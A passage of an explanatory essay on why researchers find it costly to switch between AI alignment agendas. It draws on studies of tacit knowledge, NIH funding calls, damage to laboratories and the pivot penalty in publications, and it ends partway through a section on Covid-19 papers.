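# Specialized skills and switching costs as limits on moving research effort between AI alignment agendas

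## Why research effort is costly to move

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. The field has no settled method, and its researchers pursue several lines of work based on different guesses about what will go wrong and what would help. Some of those guesses will turn out to be wrong. When one does, the people who worked on it would be more useful elsewhere, so it matters how well their skills transfer.

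An investor who loses faith in one company can move money to another in an afternoon, losing only a small fee. An interpretability researcher, who studies how trained neural networks compute, cannot switch that quickly to learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from how much data. Almost nothing in the study guides for these two fields would prepare someone for both. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) asks newcomers to code a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and to practise techniques such as activation patching, in which the researcher swaps internal signals between two runs of a model to see which of them matter for the output. Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* starts with eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science, from computational complexity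 to category theory, before it gets to AI.

The general reason research effort is costly to move is that knowledge and skill, which economists call human capital, cannot be handed from one person to another like physical goods. Each person starts with very little and can learn only so much in a year (Benjamin Jones, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, 2008).

### Agendas and switching costs

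An agenda is a line of research that several people pursue over years, with a shared goal and shared methods. The borders between agendas are fuzzy. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of the field, sorts the work into about 70 agendas. Under its *Methodology* page, work can be grouped into an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or just ties among leaders and collaborators.

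Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* defines scalable oversight as work aimed at keeping AI systems aligned where people cannot directly evaluate their outputs. One method is debate, in which two systems argue against each other to make it easier for a judge to find the truth. Agent foundations researchers look for clear mathematical accounts of concepts such as agency and rational decision, which a plan for aligning a very capable system might rely on. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that specifies what it means for one agent to be aligned with another.

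The switching cost is what a researcher or team loses by changing agenda, such as output during retraining, tools, collaborators and reputation. It depends more on how much the agendas' methods differ than on how much their aims differ. A researcher who moves from debate to weak-to-strong generalization (using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one) tests a different idea but still works with language models and can reuse much of the code and most of the know-how. A researcher loses more by moving from interpretability to the learning-theoretic agenda, because few everyday skills carry over even though the aim of making AI safe stays the same.

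### What a mover has to rebuild

Researchers who switch agendas can see in advance the explicit knowledge they will need, which is in books and papers. Kosoy's agenda, for example, has a reading list and a recorded course, *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, for people who need the background before they can work on it. The reading is long but finite, so a researcher can plan for it.

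Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows but cannot write down, or does not think of writing down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is a classic case study of it. Collins followed laboratories trying to copy the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique came from.

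Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or exchanged staff with them. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved a longer stay, such as a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The experts could not pass on everything that mattered, because they did not know all of it themselves. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group could not manage the machining and, by Collins's estimate, lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail,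 and both lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who knew the details but had never built the laser.

In a later, longer case, Western groups needed about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western groups. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture.

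Building lasers is very different from alignment research, and Collins himself calls the case untypical, probably in a way that favours his argument, because the field was so new that nobody had learned the craft as a student and much of the craft was in visible hardware. Alignment is also new, but much of its apparatus is software, and anyone can copy a colleague's code exactly, which nobody could do with a laser. That ought to make the craft of running experiments easier to pass on. But copying code does not pass on judgement, which Nanda calls research taste, the intuitions an experienced researcher uses to tell a promising idea from a dead end. He gives newcomers at most a month to learn the basic tools and expects taste to develop slowly, and he warns that beginners often feel sure of a direction well before they learn to doubt their bad ideas. A researcher with a long record of being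 right in another agenda may be more prone to this than a student.

A library for reading the internal signals of language models is almost useless to someone who proves theorems about idealized agents, however many years a group has spent on it. A working team is even harder to replace than its tools. Jones retells the invention of the microprocessor, in which Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the architecture but did not really know how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history he quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A researcher who changes agenda alone loses the teammates who supplied this kind of essential knowledge. A team that moves together keeps its habits of cooperation but may lack the specialist the new problem needs.

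Researchers who switch agendas also have to rebuild their reputation with reviewers, funders and colleagues who might help them. Nearly every laboratory in Collins's study preferred to give information to those who had something to give in return, and a newcomer has little to offer. Eleven of his twelve transfers grew out of earlier exchanges or acquaintance, and the other, which began with a letter, looked very fragile at first. Papers also tend to do worse the further they are from a researcher's earlier work, an effect known as the pivot penalty.

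### General and specific skill

Some skills remain useful after a move. In his chapter *Investment in Human Capital* (1994, first version 1962), the economist Gary Becker distinguishes general training, which is useful in many firms, from specific training, which raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else. For example, a doctor who trains at one hospital is useful at another, while knowledge of how one company runs its affairs is much less useful outside it. Much on-the-job training falls between the two, and Becker treats it as the sum of a general and a specific part.

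The distinction between general and firm-specific skills also applies to research agendas. The ability to run and debug a training job on a cluster of processors is general because interpretability, scalable oversight and most commercial machine learning work all use it. Knowing how to train and read a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal signals into features a person can interpret, is largely specific to interpretability. A researcher who leaves interpretability for another agenda can still use the first skill but loses the use of most of the second.

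Becker's analysis also explains some immobility that might look like stubbornness. A firm whose sales fall will lay off its specifically trained workers last, because they still produce more than their wage and their training has already been paid for. Similarly, a researcher can have good reason to stay in an agenda whose prospects have worsened slightly, since she is still far better at it than at anything else. Becker calls capital invested in specific training "very illiquid" and reasons that workers and firms will be less willing to pay for it the more likely they are to part. Researchers who expect to leave an agenda within two years likewise have less reason to learn it in depth, so a field full of them would move easily but might not discover much.

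### The burden of knowledge

Researchers tend to need more specialized skills as a field ages. Jones describes a "burden of knowledge," in which each generation of inventors has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves less of their careers for inventing, or specialize more narrowly, which forces them to work in teams.

He looked for it in United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Age at first invention, his proxy for length of education, rose by 0.66 years a decade among people who first appeared in the records after 1985, aged between 25 and 35. To measure specialization, he checked how often a lone inventor's next patent, applied for within three years, was in a different technical field. That rate fell by about 6% a decade. In fields where patents build on a larger tree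 of earlier patents, teams are bigger and lone inventors change field less often. Age at first invention hardly varies between fields, though, and is about 29 in 31 of the 36 he distinguishes. He explains this by arguing that people choosing a career will not study longer for the same expected income, so people in deep fields specialize more narrowly instead of studying for more years.

Inventors with longer gaps between patents were also more likely to have changed field, which fits the idea that they needed the time to retrain, though this evidence is indirect. The rest of the evidence also has limits. Jones could match birth dates to only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and that quarter was not a random sample. Inventors who stay in one field may also be able to leave but not want to.

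The burden of learning a new field probably varies between alignment agendas. Interpretability is young, and Nanda says in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that it was tiny when he joined and that a person can very quickly become one of the most experienced in a small, fast-growing field. The learning-theoretic agenda is also young, but it builds on old and deep mathematics. A theorist might therefore run respectable interpretability experiments within months, while an experimenter moving to the learning-theoretic agenda might need years to learn the mathematics. This is a guess based on study guides for beginners, and a strong experimenter may need only a small part of the mathematics to be useful.

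### Three ways to shift effort

Effort can reach a new agenda when incumbents (researchers already working on another agenda) move to it, when entrants choose it, or when AI systems take on the work. Incumbents bear the full switching cost, but they bring general skill and experience finishing projects.

Entrants to the field have no specific skill to lose, and funders and mentors can steer them before they specialize, but they need teaching. Judging by Collins's go-betweens, their teachers must themselves practise the agenda, and an agenda that suddenly matters may have few such people. One inventor of the laser told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a year. Entrants also arrive gradually. The field grows by around 20% a year, according to the *Methodology* page, so if nobody left, one year's entrants would make up a sixth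 of the field at the end of that year.

AI systems would avoid much of this difficulty if they could do the research. A model's skill is stored in its weights, which a laboratory can copy like any other file, so it is more like Jones's physical property than human capital, and a thousand copies could start on the new agenda at once. But a model that has learned mostly from written sources may lack some of the skill it needs, because such sources were not enough for the laser builders, and the few practitioners of a small agenda may have put little of their research taste into writing. A model can also learn by trying things, though, and it can run a great many experiments where they are quick and cheap.

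### Retraining time and moving loss

Retraining time, written s, is how long a person who changes agenda takes to become fully productive in the new one. Moving loss, written k, is the share of the mover's remaining output that the move destroys. If T is the time left in which the work can still be of use, then

k = s/T.

If an interpretability researcher needs six months to become fully productive in scalable oversight and has five years left, k is 0.5/5, or 0.1, so by moving she loses a tenth of the work she would otherwise have done. With one year left, she loses half. If she moves to the learning-theoretic agenda instead and needs two years to become fully productive, she loses 40% of that work with five years left and all of it with two years left.

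The formula assumes that she produces nothing during retraining and works at full rate from the day it ends. If her output instead climbs steadily from zero over the same period, she loses only half as much, s/2T. The formula leaves out the hours colleagues spend teaching her and the loss to her old team, which is now one member short. She also loses a larger share of her remaining work the later she moves, which is an argument for placing people well at the start. Unless something shortens s, moving to scalable oversight would take up a tenth of her remaining work today and a fifth in two and a half years.

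## What it costs to redirect a biomedical laboratory

The retraining times in the last example are guesses, but biomedicine offers some measurements. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, keeps records of who applied for which grants. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used those records to estimate how much funding it takes to make scientists change direction. He found that even a move to slightly different topics requires a substantial amount.

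### What an application reveals

Scientists who want NIH money normally propose their own ideas, which other scientists judge. In a Request for Applications, the NIH chooses the topic, such as opioid abuse therapy or childhood brain tumours, sets money aside for it, and convenes a panel to review only the proposals for that call. Myers wrote in a 2019 article for the London School of Economics that the calls he studied each offered roughly $2–3 million. Scientists are free to ignore the calls, and anyone whose application fails can revise it and enter it in the ordinary competition.

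If a scientist applies to a funding call far from her own work, economists infer that the chance of the money is worth more to her than the trouble of changing. They call this method revealed preference. Funding calls differ in how much money they offer and how far they lie from a scientist's current work, so economists can use the pattern of applications to estimate how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose work is further from the topic.

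To measure distance, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers. The algorithm scores two documents a and b by the topics they share:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ).

Here fⱼ is how often topic j occurs in the whole literature, and λⱼ,ₓ rises with the number of times it occurs in document x. Two documents score high when the same rare topics occur often in both, so a shared focus on one unusual virus raises the score much more than a shared mention of DNA.

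A call leaves applicants some choice of project, so a scientist's distance from the call is not exactly how far they would have to move. Myers could measure both distances for the scientists who applied, and he used the relation between them to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depends on the scientist's similarity to the call, the money offered and the number of rivals the scientist would expect. Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the amount of similarity a scientist will give up for more money. Rivals make this harder to estimate, because a topic that is attractive for some unrecorded reason draws many applicants. Myers used a prediction of how many scientists would apply, based on their similarity to the call and its other features, instead of the actual number of rivals.

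### The price of a change

The estimates cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the average chance that the scientist applied was 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the model, in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of closeness is about three to nine times that of money across the versions that measure both in standard deviations, and about twice as large when Myers uses logarithms, which compare proportional changes.

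According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity between their work and a funding call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts scientists who were already doing nearly the same work.

Myers's estimate of the cost of changing a scientist's direction depends on the version of his work. In the 2018 draft, a change of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In his 2019 article, Myers says a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The published 2020 paper gives no figure in its abstract, but its online appendix repeats the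 fourfold increase.

Myers illustrates the scale with a virologist whose last project was a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. She would choose the immunodeficiency vaccine over the dengue trial only if she expected four times the grant money, even though most outsiders would say that she had stayed in the same field.

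The 2019 figure of $4 million for a 30% change is about twice the average award in the appendix, which is $1.9 million over a grant's life. Yet Myers says that changes of this size are common in his data, so many scientists evidently make them for far less. His estimate describes what a typical scientist would need, and those who move probably include many with a new idea or unusually low switching costs. Scientists also cannot take grant money home, so they may ask for far more of it than the move would cost them in dollars.

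Myers's $4 million estimate cannot be converted into a retraining time. He treats it as a mixture of tangible costs, such as instruments that routinely cost over $100,000 each, and intangible ones, including scientists' preferences about their work. Someone who could learn a new subject in a month might still refuse to work on it because she finds it dull.

The way the NIH chooses topics may also bias the estimated price. Its staff told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. If scientists dislike these areas for reasons other than distance from their own work, and the NIH offers larger sums for them, the estimate will understate the effect of money. Congress also presses for calls on particular diseases, and its preferences tend to follow disease burden and scientific opportunity, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

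Comparing award sizes gives a rougher check on the cost of redirecting scientists. If scientists could change subject for free, they would enter whichever competition paid better until expected awards were equal, so a lasting difference suggests that one competition costs more to enter. Myers found that first-year awards under calls were about 9% larger than ordinary awards in the same area and year, and about 22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. This premium is far below a fourfold increase, probably because the calls drew mainly people whose research was already close to the requested subjects.

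### Whether the change lasted

To measure the effect of the money, Myers needed to compare winners and losers who were otherwise alike, and the structure of the NIH made this comparison possible. Panels grouped by scientific subject rate the proposals, but institutes that mostly deal with particular diseases fund them, and some institutes have tighter budgets than others. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded.

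In his 2019 article, Myers reports that grant winners published more than losers, and that their papers were closer to the objectives of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, around when NIH research grants commonly end. Myers takes this as a sign that a lasting change may need much larger grants. Scientists who never wanted to change may also have gone back as soon as they could, in which case a larger grant would only delay their return.

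The calls may still have been worth the extra cost, which Myers says in the published abstract "may be more than offset" by the more productive scientists who pursue these grants. Myers was more cautious in the 2018 draft, finding that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. Applicants to calls and applicants to ordinary competitions had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author beforehand, about 17 each. Afterwards, applicants to calls published 10.3 and the others 9.0, though these are raw averages that include unsuccessful applicants. Myers also found no clear difference between the two kinds of grant in how much winning raised the standing of the journals that scientists published in, so the case for the offset depends mostly on the number of papers.

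### Funding gaps and the people in a laboratory

Myers studies individual scientists, but most biomedical work is done in laboratories with staff, and a change of direction can leave a laboratory with a gap in funding. Studies of late grant renewals show how such a gap affects a team. The R01, the usual grant for running an independent NIH-funded laboratory, lasts four or five years and can then be renewed, but the renewal sometimes comes late.

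In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) tracked laboratories' spending from three months before such a delay to a year after it. The interrupted laboratories cut their spending by half over the period, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, though scientists with other grants could maintain some of these payments.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked grant payments to tax records to see where laboratory staff worked next and what they earned. The payment data came from 33 universities that received about a third of federal research money, according to the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*. The researchers compared changes in outcomes for staff whose laboratory had a funding interruption of more than 30 days with changes for staff whose laboratory did not.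 All the laboratories eventually had their grants renewed.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* reports in its abstract that, in laboratories with only one R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States afterwards by 3 percentage points, or 40%. That implies a rate of about 7.5% without an interruption. It also reports that about half of the people pushed out of work appear to have left the country permanently, and that they were 90% less likely to publish. These losses are a small share of a laboratory's staff, but the funding was only delayed. A funder who closes one line of work and opens another a year later would probably lose more people, because nobody could promise them that the money was coming.

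### Laboratories that lost their tools

The output of most laboratories also depends heavily on equipment and materials, as disasters show. In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two cancer research laboratories. The university put the damage at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

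Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 events that damaged laboratories, including fires, storms, technical failures and attacks by activists. They left out cases that killed or injured people or suggested carelessness. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories to 244 scientists elsewhere with similar fields, career stages and publication records, and compared the two groups before and after each event.

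The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. The fall was about twice as large for the top 5% of papers by quality as for the bottom half. The shock of the event itself is unlikely to explain the result, because colleagues in the same departments who lost nothing and scientists with less than $100,000 of damage did about as well as the scientists they were matched with.

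Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, had at most a two-year dip in output. Those who lost specialized equipment and materials, which they had made themselves for a particular line of research, had a lasting fall in output. They also changed research direction more, judging by the share of new keywords in their papers.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this with a model in which a scientist uses generic equipment to build up specialized equipment, and then uses that to produce results. Specialized equipment is worth little on another topic, so it ties her to the old one. With a long career ahead, she switches only if

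A₂/A₁ > (1 + θK/G)^(β+1),

where A₁ and A₂ are the productivity of the old and new topics, K is her stock of specialized equipment, G is her stock of generic equipment, θ is the rate at which generic equipment loses its value, and β is how much specialized equipment matters for results. Suppose that θ is 0.1 a year, β is 0.5, and K is five times G, which is what five years of full-time building with her present equipment would give her. These values are only an illustration. The new topic then has to be about 84% more productive before a move is worth it. If a fire destroys K, the right-hand side falls to 1, and any better topic will do.

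As the model predicted, heads of older laboratories that lost specialized equipment changed direction the most, and their output recovered. Heads of newer laboratories stayed on their topic, and their output did not recover. Some scientists may therefore have been stuck on fading topics because of what they had already built. But Baruffaldi and Gaessler concede that heads of older laboratories may also have more seniority, resources and collaborators, which could have helped them recover. *Fire & mice* (2020) similarly finds that scientists affected by a shock to research supplies then published more on topics that were new to them.

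Departments seem to recover from such losses better than individuals do. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the bombing of universities in the Second World War with the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany. Losing 10% of physical capital temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, while losing 10% of human capital caused a lasting reduction of 0.2 standard deviations. A department can renovate its buildings or hire people with different skills, but this does not help the scientist who lost 14 years of work.

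### What carries over to alignment

Tools should constrain alignment researchers less than they constrain biomedical researchers. A group can use the same processors for interpretability one week and scalable oversight the next. The specialized tools are mostly code, datasets and trained models, which a researcher who switches agendas can copy from her new colleagues.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model also gives a different result when a scientist rents generic equipment and can always get more. If θ is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, and she should move to any better topic at once. This holds only if she has unlimited time. Otherwise, she has less time left to rebuild than she had to build, and some of the barrier returns. The main barrier in alignment is therefore likely to be retraining time.

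For the same reason, the evidence on people matters more here than the evidence on equipment. The departments Waldinger studied never made up for the scientists they lost. A small alignment group that runs on one grant is much like the single-R01 laboratories that lost staff over a late renewal. A funder can avoid the worst of these losses by approving the new work before the old money ends. Such delays are still a problem at the NIH. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* reports that one institute warned it might leave as much as $500 million unused because it lacked the staff to process grants.

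Myers's prices are a poor guide for alignment researchers who don't choose their own topics. Myers (2016) notes in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that officials who want to influence academic research must change incentives and let scientists respond. That describes university researchers and independent grantees in alignment fairly well. A company can assign its staff to other work without offering them four times the money, although they still have to learn the new subject and can resign.

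A call for applications in alignment would also have fewer people to draw on. Myers counts roughly 140,000 potential applicants, so if each has a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying, a call brings in about 77 applicants. In a field of a thousand, the same chance would bring in about one applicant for every two calls. Alignment funders make fewer calls, so each should get a larger share of the field's attention, but there may still be nobody whose work is close enough to a neglected agenda to answer a call for it.

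But if the work has to be done soon, it matters less that the effect fades after four to five years. A funder who thinks alignment research has five years to be useful does not need anyone to stay on a new agenda for longer than that.

### Grants that pay for retraining

In 2019, Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, and wrote that major funding agencies spent "virtually zero" on such adjustments. Grants nearly always pay for producing knowledge and writing papers, so a scientist who wants to change subject must learn the new one on money meant for something else. Her next application will show a gap in her publications, followed by papers that are less successful because of the pivot penalty. She bears most of this burden herself, while much of the benefit of moving to a better topic goes to other people.

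A retraining grant would pay a researcher's salary while she learns, with no papers expected from that period. If six months is enough to move from interpretability to scalable oversight, the grant would be modest. It should also cover the people who work with her, since Tham found that most of the cut falls on staff pay when funding stops. Alignment training programmes already do something similar for people at the start of their careers, but an experienced researcher with a salary and a team has more to lose by stopping work for half a year.

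How well such a grant would work depends on the reasons behind Myers's price. If scientists stay where they are because they lack the time to learn a new subject, paying for that time removes much of the obstacle. If they stay because they like their subject, the grant will mostly attract people who were about to move anyway, and the rest may return to their old work when the money runs out, like the winners of NIH calls. The disasters are some evidence that taste is not the whole explanation, because scientists changed direction more after losing specialized equipment, and the loss presumably didn't change how much they liked their old topic.

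A funder could test this fairly cheaply by offering more retraining grants than it can pay for at first, drawing lots among qualified applicants, and checking after two and five years which of them are working on the new agenda. The results would be noisy with only a few dozen applicants, but they would measure the cost of retraining more directly than Myers's calls could.

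## What happens to papers when scientists change subject

Myers found that it takes a lot of funding to get scientists to change direction. One reason could be that they expect their work to do worse afterwards, and on average it does. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* by comparing tens of millions of papers with their authors' earlier work. The burden of knowledge, an idea from team member Benjamin Jones, predicts such a penalty, because narrow specialists have more to learn when they move.

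### How to compute pivot size

The team treated the journals a paper cites as a rough record of the knowledge behind it. An earlier version of the study, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, gives the formula. For each new paper they counted how often it cites each journal, and they made the same count for everything the author had published in the previous three years. Then

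pivot size = 1 − (N · P) / (‖N‖ × ‖P‖),

where N is the list of counts for the new paper and P the list for the earlier ones. N · P is the sum, over all journals, of one count times the other, and ‖N‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts.

Suppose a virologist's recent papers cite the *Journal of Virology* 40 times and *Cell* 30 times, and her new paper cites the *Journal of Virology* 9 times and *Immunity* 12 times. Only the *Journal of Virology* appears in both lists, so N · P is 40 × 9, or 360. ‖P‖ is √(40² + 30²), or 50, and ‖N‖ is √(9² + 12²), or 15. Her pivot size is 1 − 360/750, or 0.52. It would have been 0 if the new paper had cited only her two old journals in the same proportions, even if she was asking an entirely new question, and 1 if it had cited neither. For a paper with several authors, the team averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

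Hill and colleagues give three examples of researchers who published on Covid-19 in 2020. One had worked on viruses in camels and bats, including the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, and moved to isolating the new coronavirus, with a pivot size of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a Covid vaccine and scored 0.51. The third had been studying crime statistics, and their paper on forecasting the pandemic scored 0.95. These scores seem sensible, but the median for 2020 papers unrelated to Covid was 0.60, so a score of about 0.5 is ordinary.

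If the database merged two people with the same name, it would show large pivots that never happened. To check for this, the team took ten authors with pivot sizes above 0.95 and compared all 158 of their recent papers by hand with CVs and online profiles. All ten large-pivot papers belonged to the right person, as did at least 96% of the 158.

### How much success falls

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is in the top 5% by citations for its field and year, so the average chance of a hit is 5%. They sorted 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 by pivot size. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were hits, and the share fell steadily to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

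The penalty also applies to average papers. The average paper with a very small pivot is at the 58th percentile of citations for its field and year, while the average paper with a very large one is at the 36th. Papers with small pivots were also three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to pass each threshold from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, so the data do not support treating large pivots as gambles that usually fail but occasionally succeed hugely.

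These figures cover only published papers. The team also followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. If a third of large-pivot work is never published, the 2.2% hit rate drops to about 1.5% when unpublished work is included.

Between a quarter and a half of the raw penalty seems to come from differences between the researchers who make large pivots and those who make small ones. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, the gap between the smallest and largest pivots shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9. In a smaller sample of researchers with several papers in the same field and journal, the same adjustment made the slope 45% shallower.

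When scientists enter a broad field that is new to them, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues calculate that this lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, a relative drop of 40%. They use the raw penalty, so the relative drop might be closer to 20% to 30% after accounting for which scientists pivot.

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test, and it grew steeper between 1970 and 2019 in 88% of them. Patents show a similar pattern, with hit rates of 8.0% for the smallest pivots and 3.8% for the largest. Their penalty also steepened over time in three-quarters of technology classes. One would expect this steepening from the burden of knowledge. Growth in the number of journals could also have changed what a given pivot size means for papers, but it would not affect the patent measure, which uses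 technology codes.

### Reputation or expertise

When scientists change subject, their papers may do badly because readers have never heard of them or because they know less than the specialists. Alignment funders can quickly help with a reputation problem by introducing a researcher to people in her new agenda or vouching for her work, but a lack of expertise takes time to fix.

Hill and colleagues tested the reputation explanation by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, where the readers are presumably much the same. The slope was 26% shallower than in the comparison across all of a researcher's papers. This suggests that reputation accounts for some of the penalty, probably less than half. The test is imperfect, because readers of a general journal can still know an author for her work on one subject and ignore her on another.

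The penalty appears in the first years of a career, before researchers have built a reputation, which suggests that reputation is not the main cause. It grows by only 1.6% of its starting value with each further year, which Hill and colleagues call small, though that adds up to about a third after 20 years. When they compared papers by the same person, among authors who published at the same rate, the penalty was instead steepest for people one to three years into their careers and shallowest for those with ten years or more. The estimates are imprecise, so this difference may be due to chance, but they show no sign that young researchers avoid the penalty.

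People outside the researcher's field also seem to value large-pivot work less. In the earlier version of the study, papers with very large pivots were 43% less likely to be cited in a patent than papers with very small ones. Patents with the largest pivots were also worth 29% less to the companies that owned them than patents with the smallest, as estimated from how the share price moved on the day a patent was issued. Investors reacting to a patent probably do not know what the inventor used to work on, so reputation is unlikely to explain the lower value.

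This points to a lack of expertise, although one piece of evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Papers with large pivots tend to cite combinations of journals that rarely appear together, and they lack the conventional combinations that most successful papers are built on. Hill and colleagues took this as a sign that movers know the standard knowledge of their new area less well. But when they compared papers of similar conventionality and adjusted for the remaining differences, the slope hardly changed. If movers lack expertise, this measure must miss most of what they lack, perhaps the tacit knowledge that Collins described.

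### When the old work turns out to be wrong

All of these comparisons include people who chose to change subject, and their reasons could affect the results. A researcher might leave because her old line of work had run out of ideas, or because she had a brilliant new one. To get around this, the team looked for researchers who had an outside reason to change, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on. A retraction shows them that some of the work they relied on is unsound. Of the events measured on a large scale, this is probably the closest to what happens to researchers when an agenda fails.

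Hill and colleagues found 13,455 retracted papers in their database and identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. They excluded the people who wrote the retracted papers, who might suffer in other ways. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journals and years, and who had published a similar number of papers at a similar rate. Hill and colleagues then measured how much each group changed after the retraction and subtracted the comparison group's change from the affected group's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect everyone and any fixed difference between the two groups.

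After a retraction, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.025 more than the comparison group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both effects were larger for the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, at 0.037 and 0.7 points. We would expect the people who relied on the paper most to be affected most, so this pattern makes a coincidence less likely.

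These shifts are very small. The researcher who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a Covid vaccine had a pivot about fourteen times as large as the increase in pivot size among researchers who had repeatedly cited a retracted paper. Most researchers who cited a retracted paper could presumably stop citing it and carry on. But if an alignment agenda failed, its researchers would lose most of what they had been working on, and a few would lose all of it.

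Hill and colleagues also used the retractions to estimate how much a paper's chance of being a hit falls as pivot size increases. Dividing the 0.4-point fall by the 0.025 rise in pivot size gives a fall of 16 points for an increase from 0 to 1. An average paper has only a 5% chance of being a hit, so its chance can't fall that far, but the estimate is meant for small changes. Increasing pivot size by 0.1 would lower the chance by about 1.6 points, or a third of the average. This slope is at least three times as steep as the one they get by comparing a researcher's own papers.

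The calculation assumes that a retraction harms later papers only by making their authors move. But a retraction could also make a whole topic look suspect, so that papers on it get fewer citations whether or not their authors have moved. The team's second experiment gives some reason to suspect this. In 2015, a group of psychologists tried to repeat 100 published findings and failed with 64 of them. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited a finding that failed. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, while their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 points. Dividing the second number by the first, as before, implies that a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower their chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Either much of the harm came some other way, or the estimate, from so few people, is mostly noise.

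The retraction results also don't show whether a researcher in a failing agenda would do better to move or stay, because the affected group includes people who did each. They show only what researchers lose when the work they built on fails. Staying can have disadvantages too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers two large machine learning conferences during the rise of deep learning. Scientists who kept to their old topics were cited less than others, even when compared with people who published on the same topic in the same year.

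### A new subject that everyone wanted

The Covid-19 pandemic drew researchers towards a new subject, whereas retractions push them away from their old work. By May 2020, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about Covid, a subject that hardly existed when the year began. Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 such papers in 2020. These papers had a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year, so they were typically further from their authors' earlier work.

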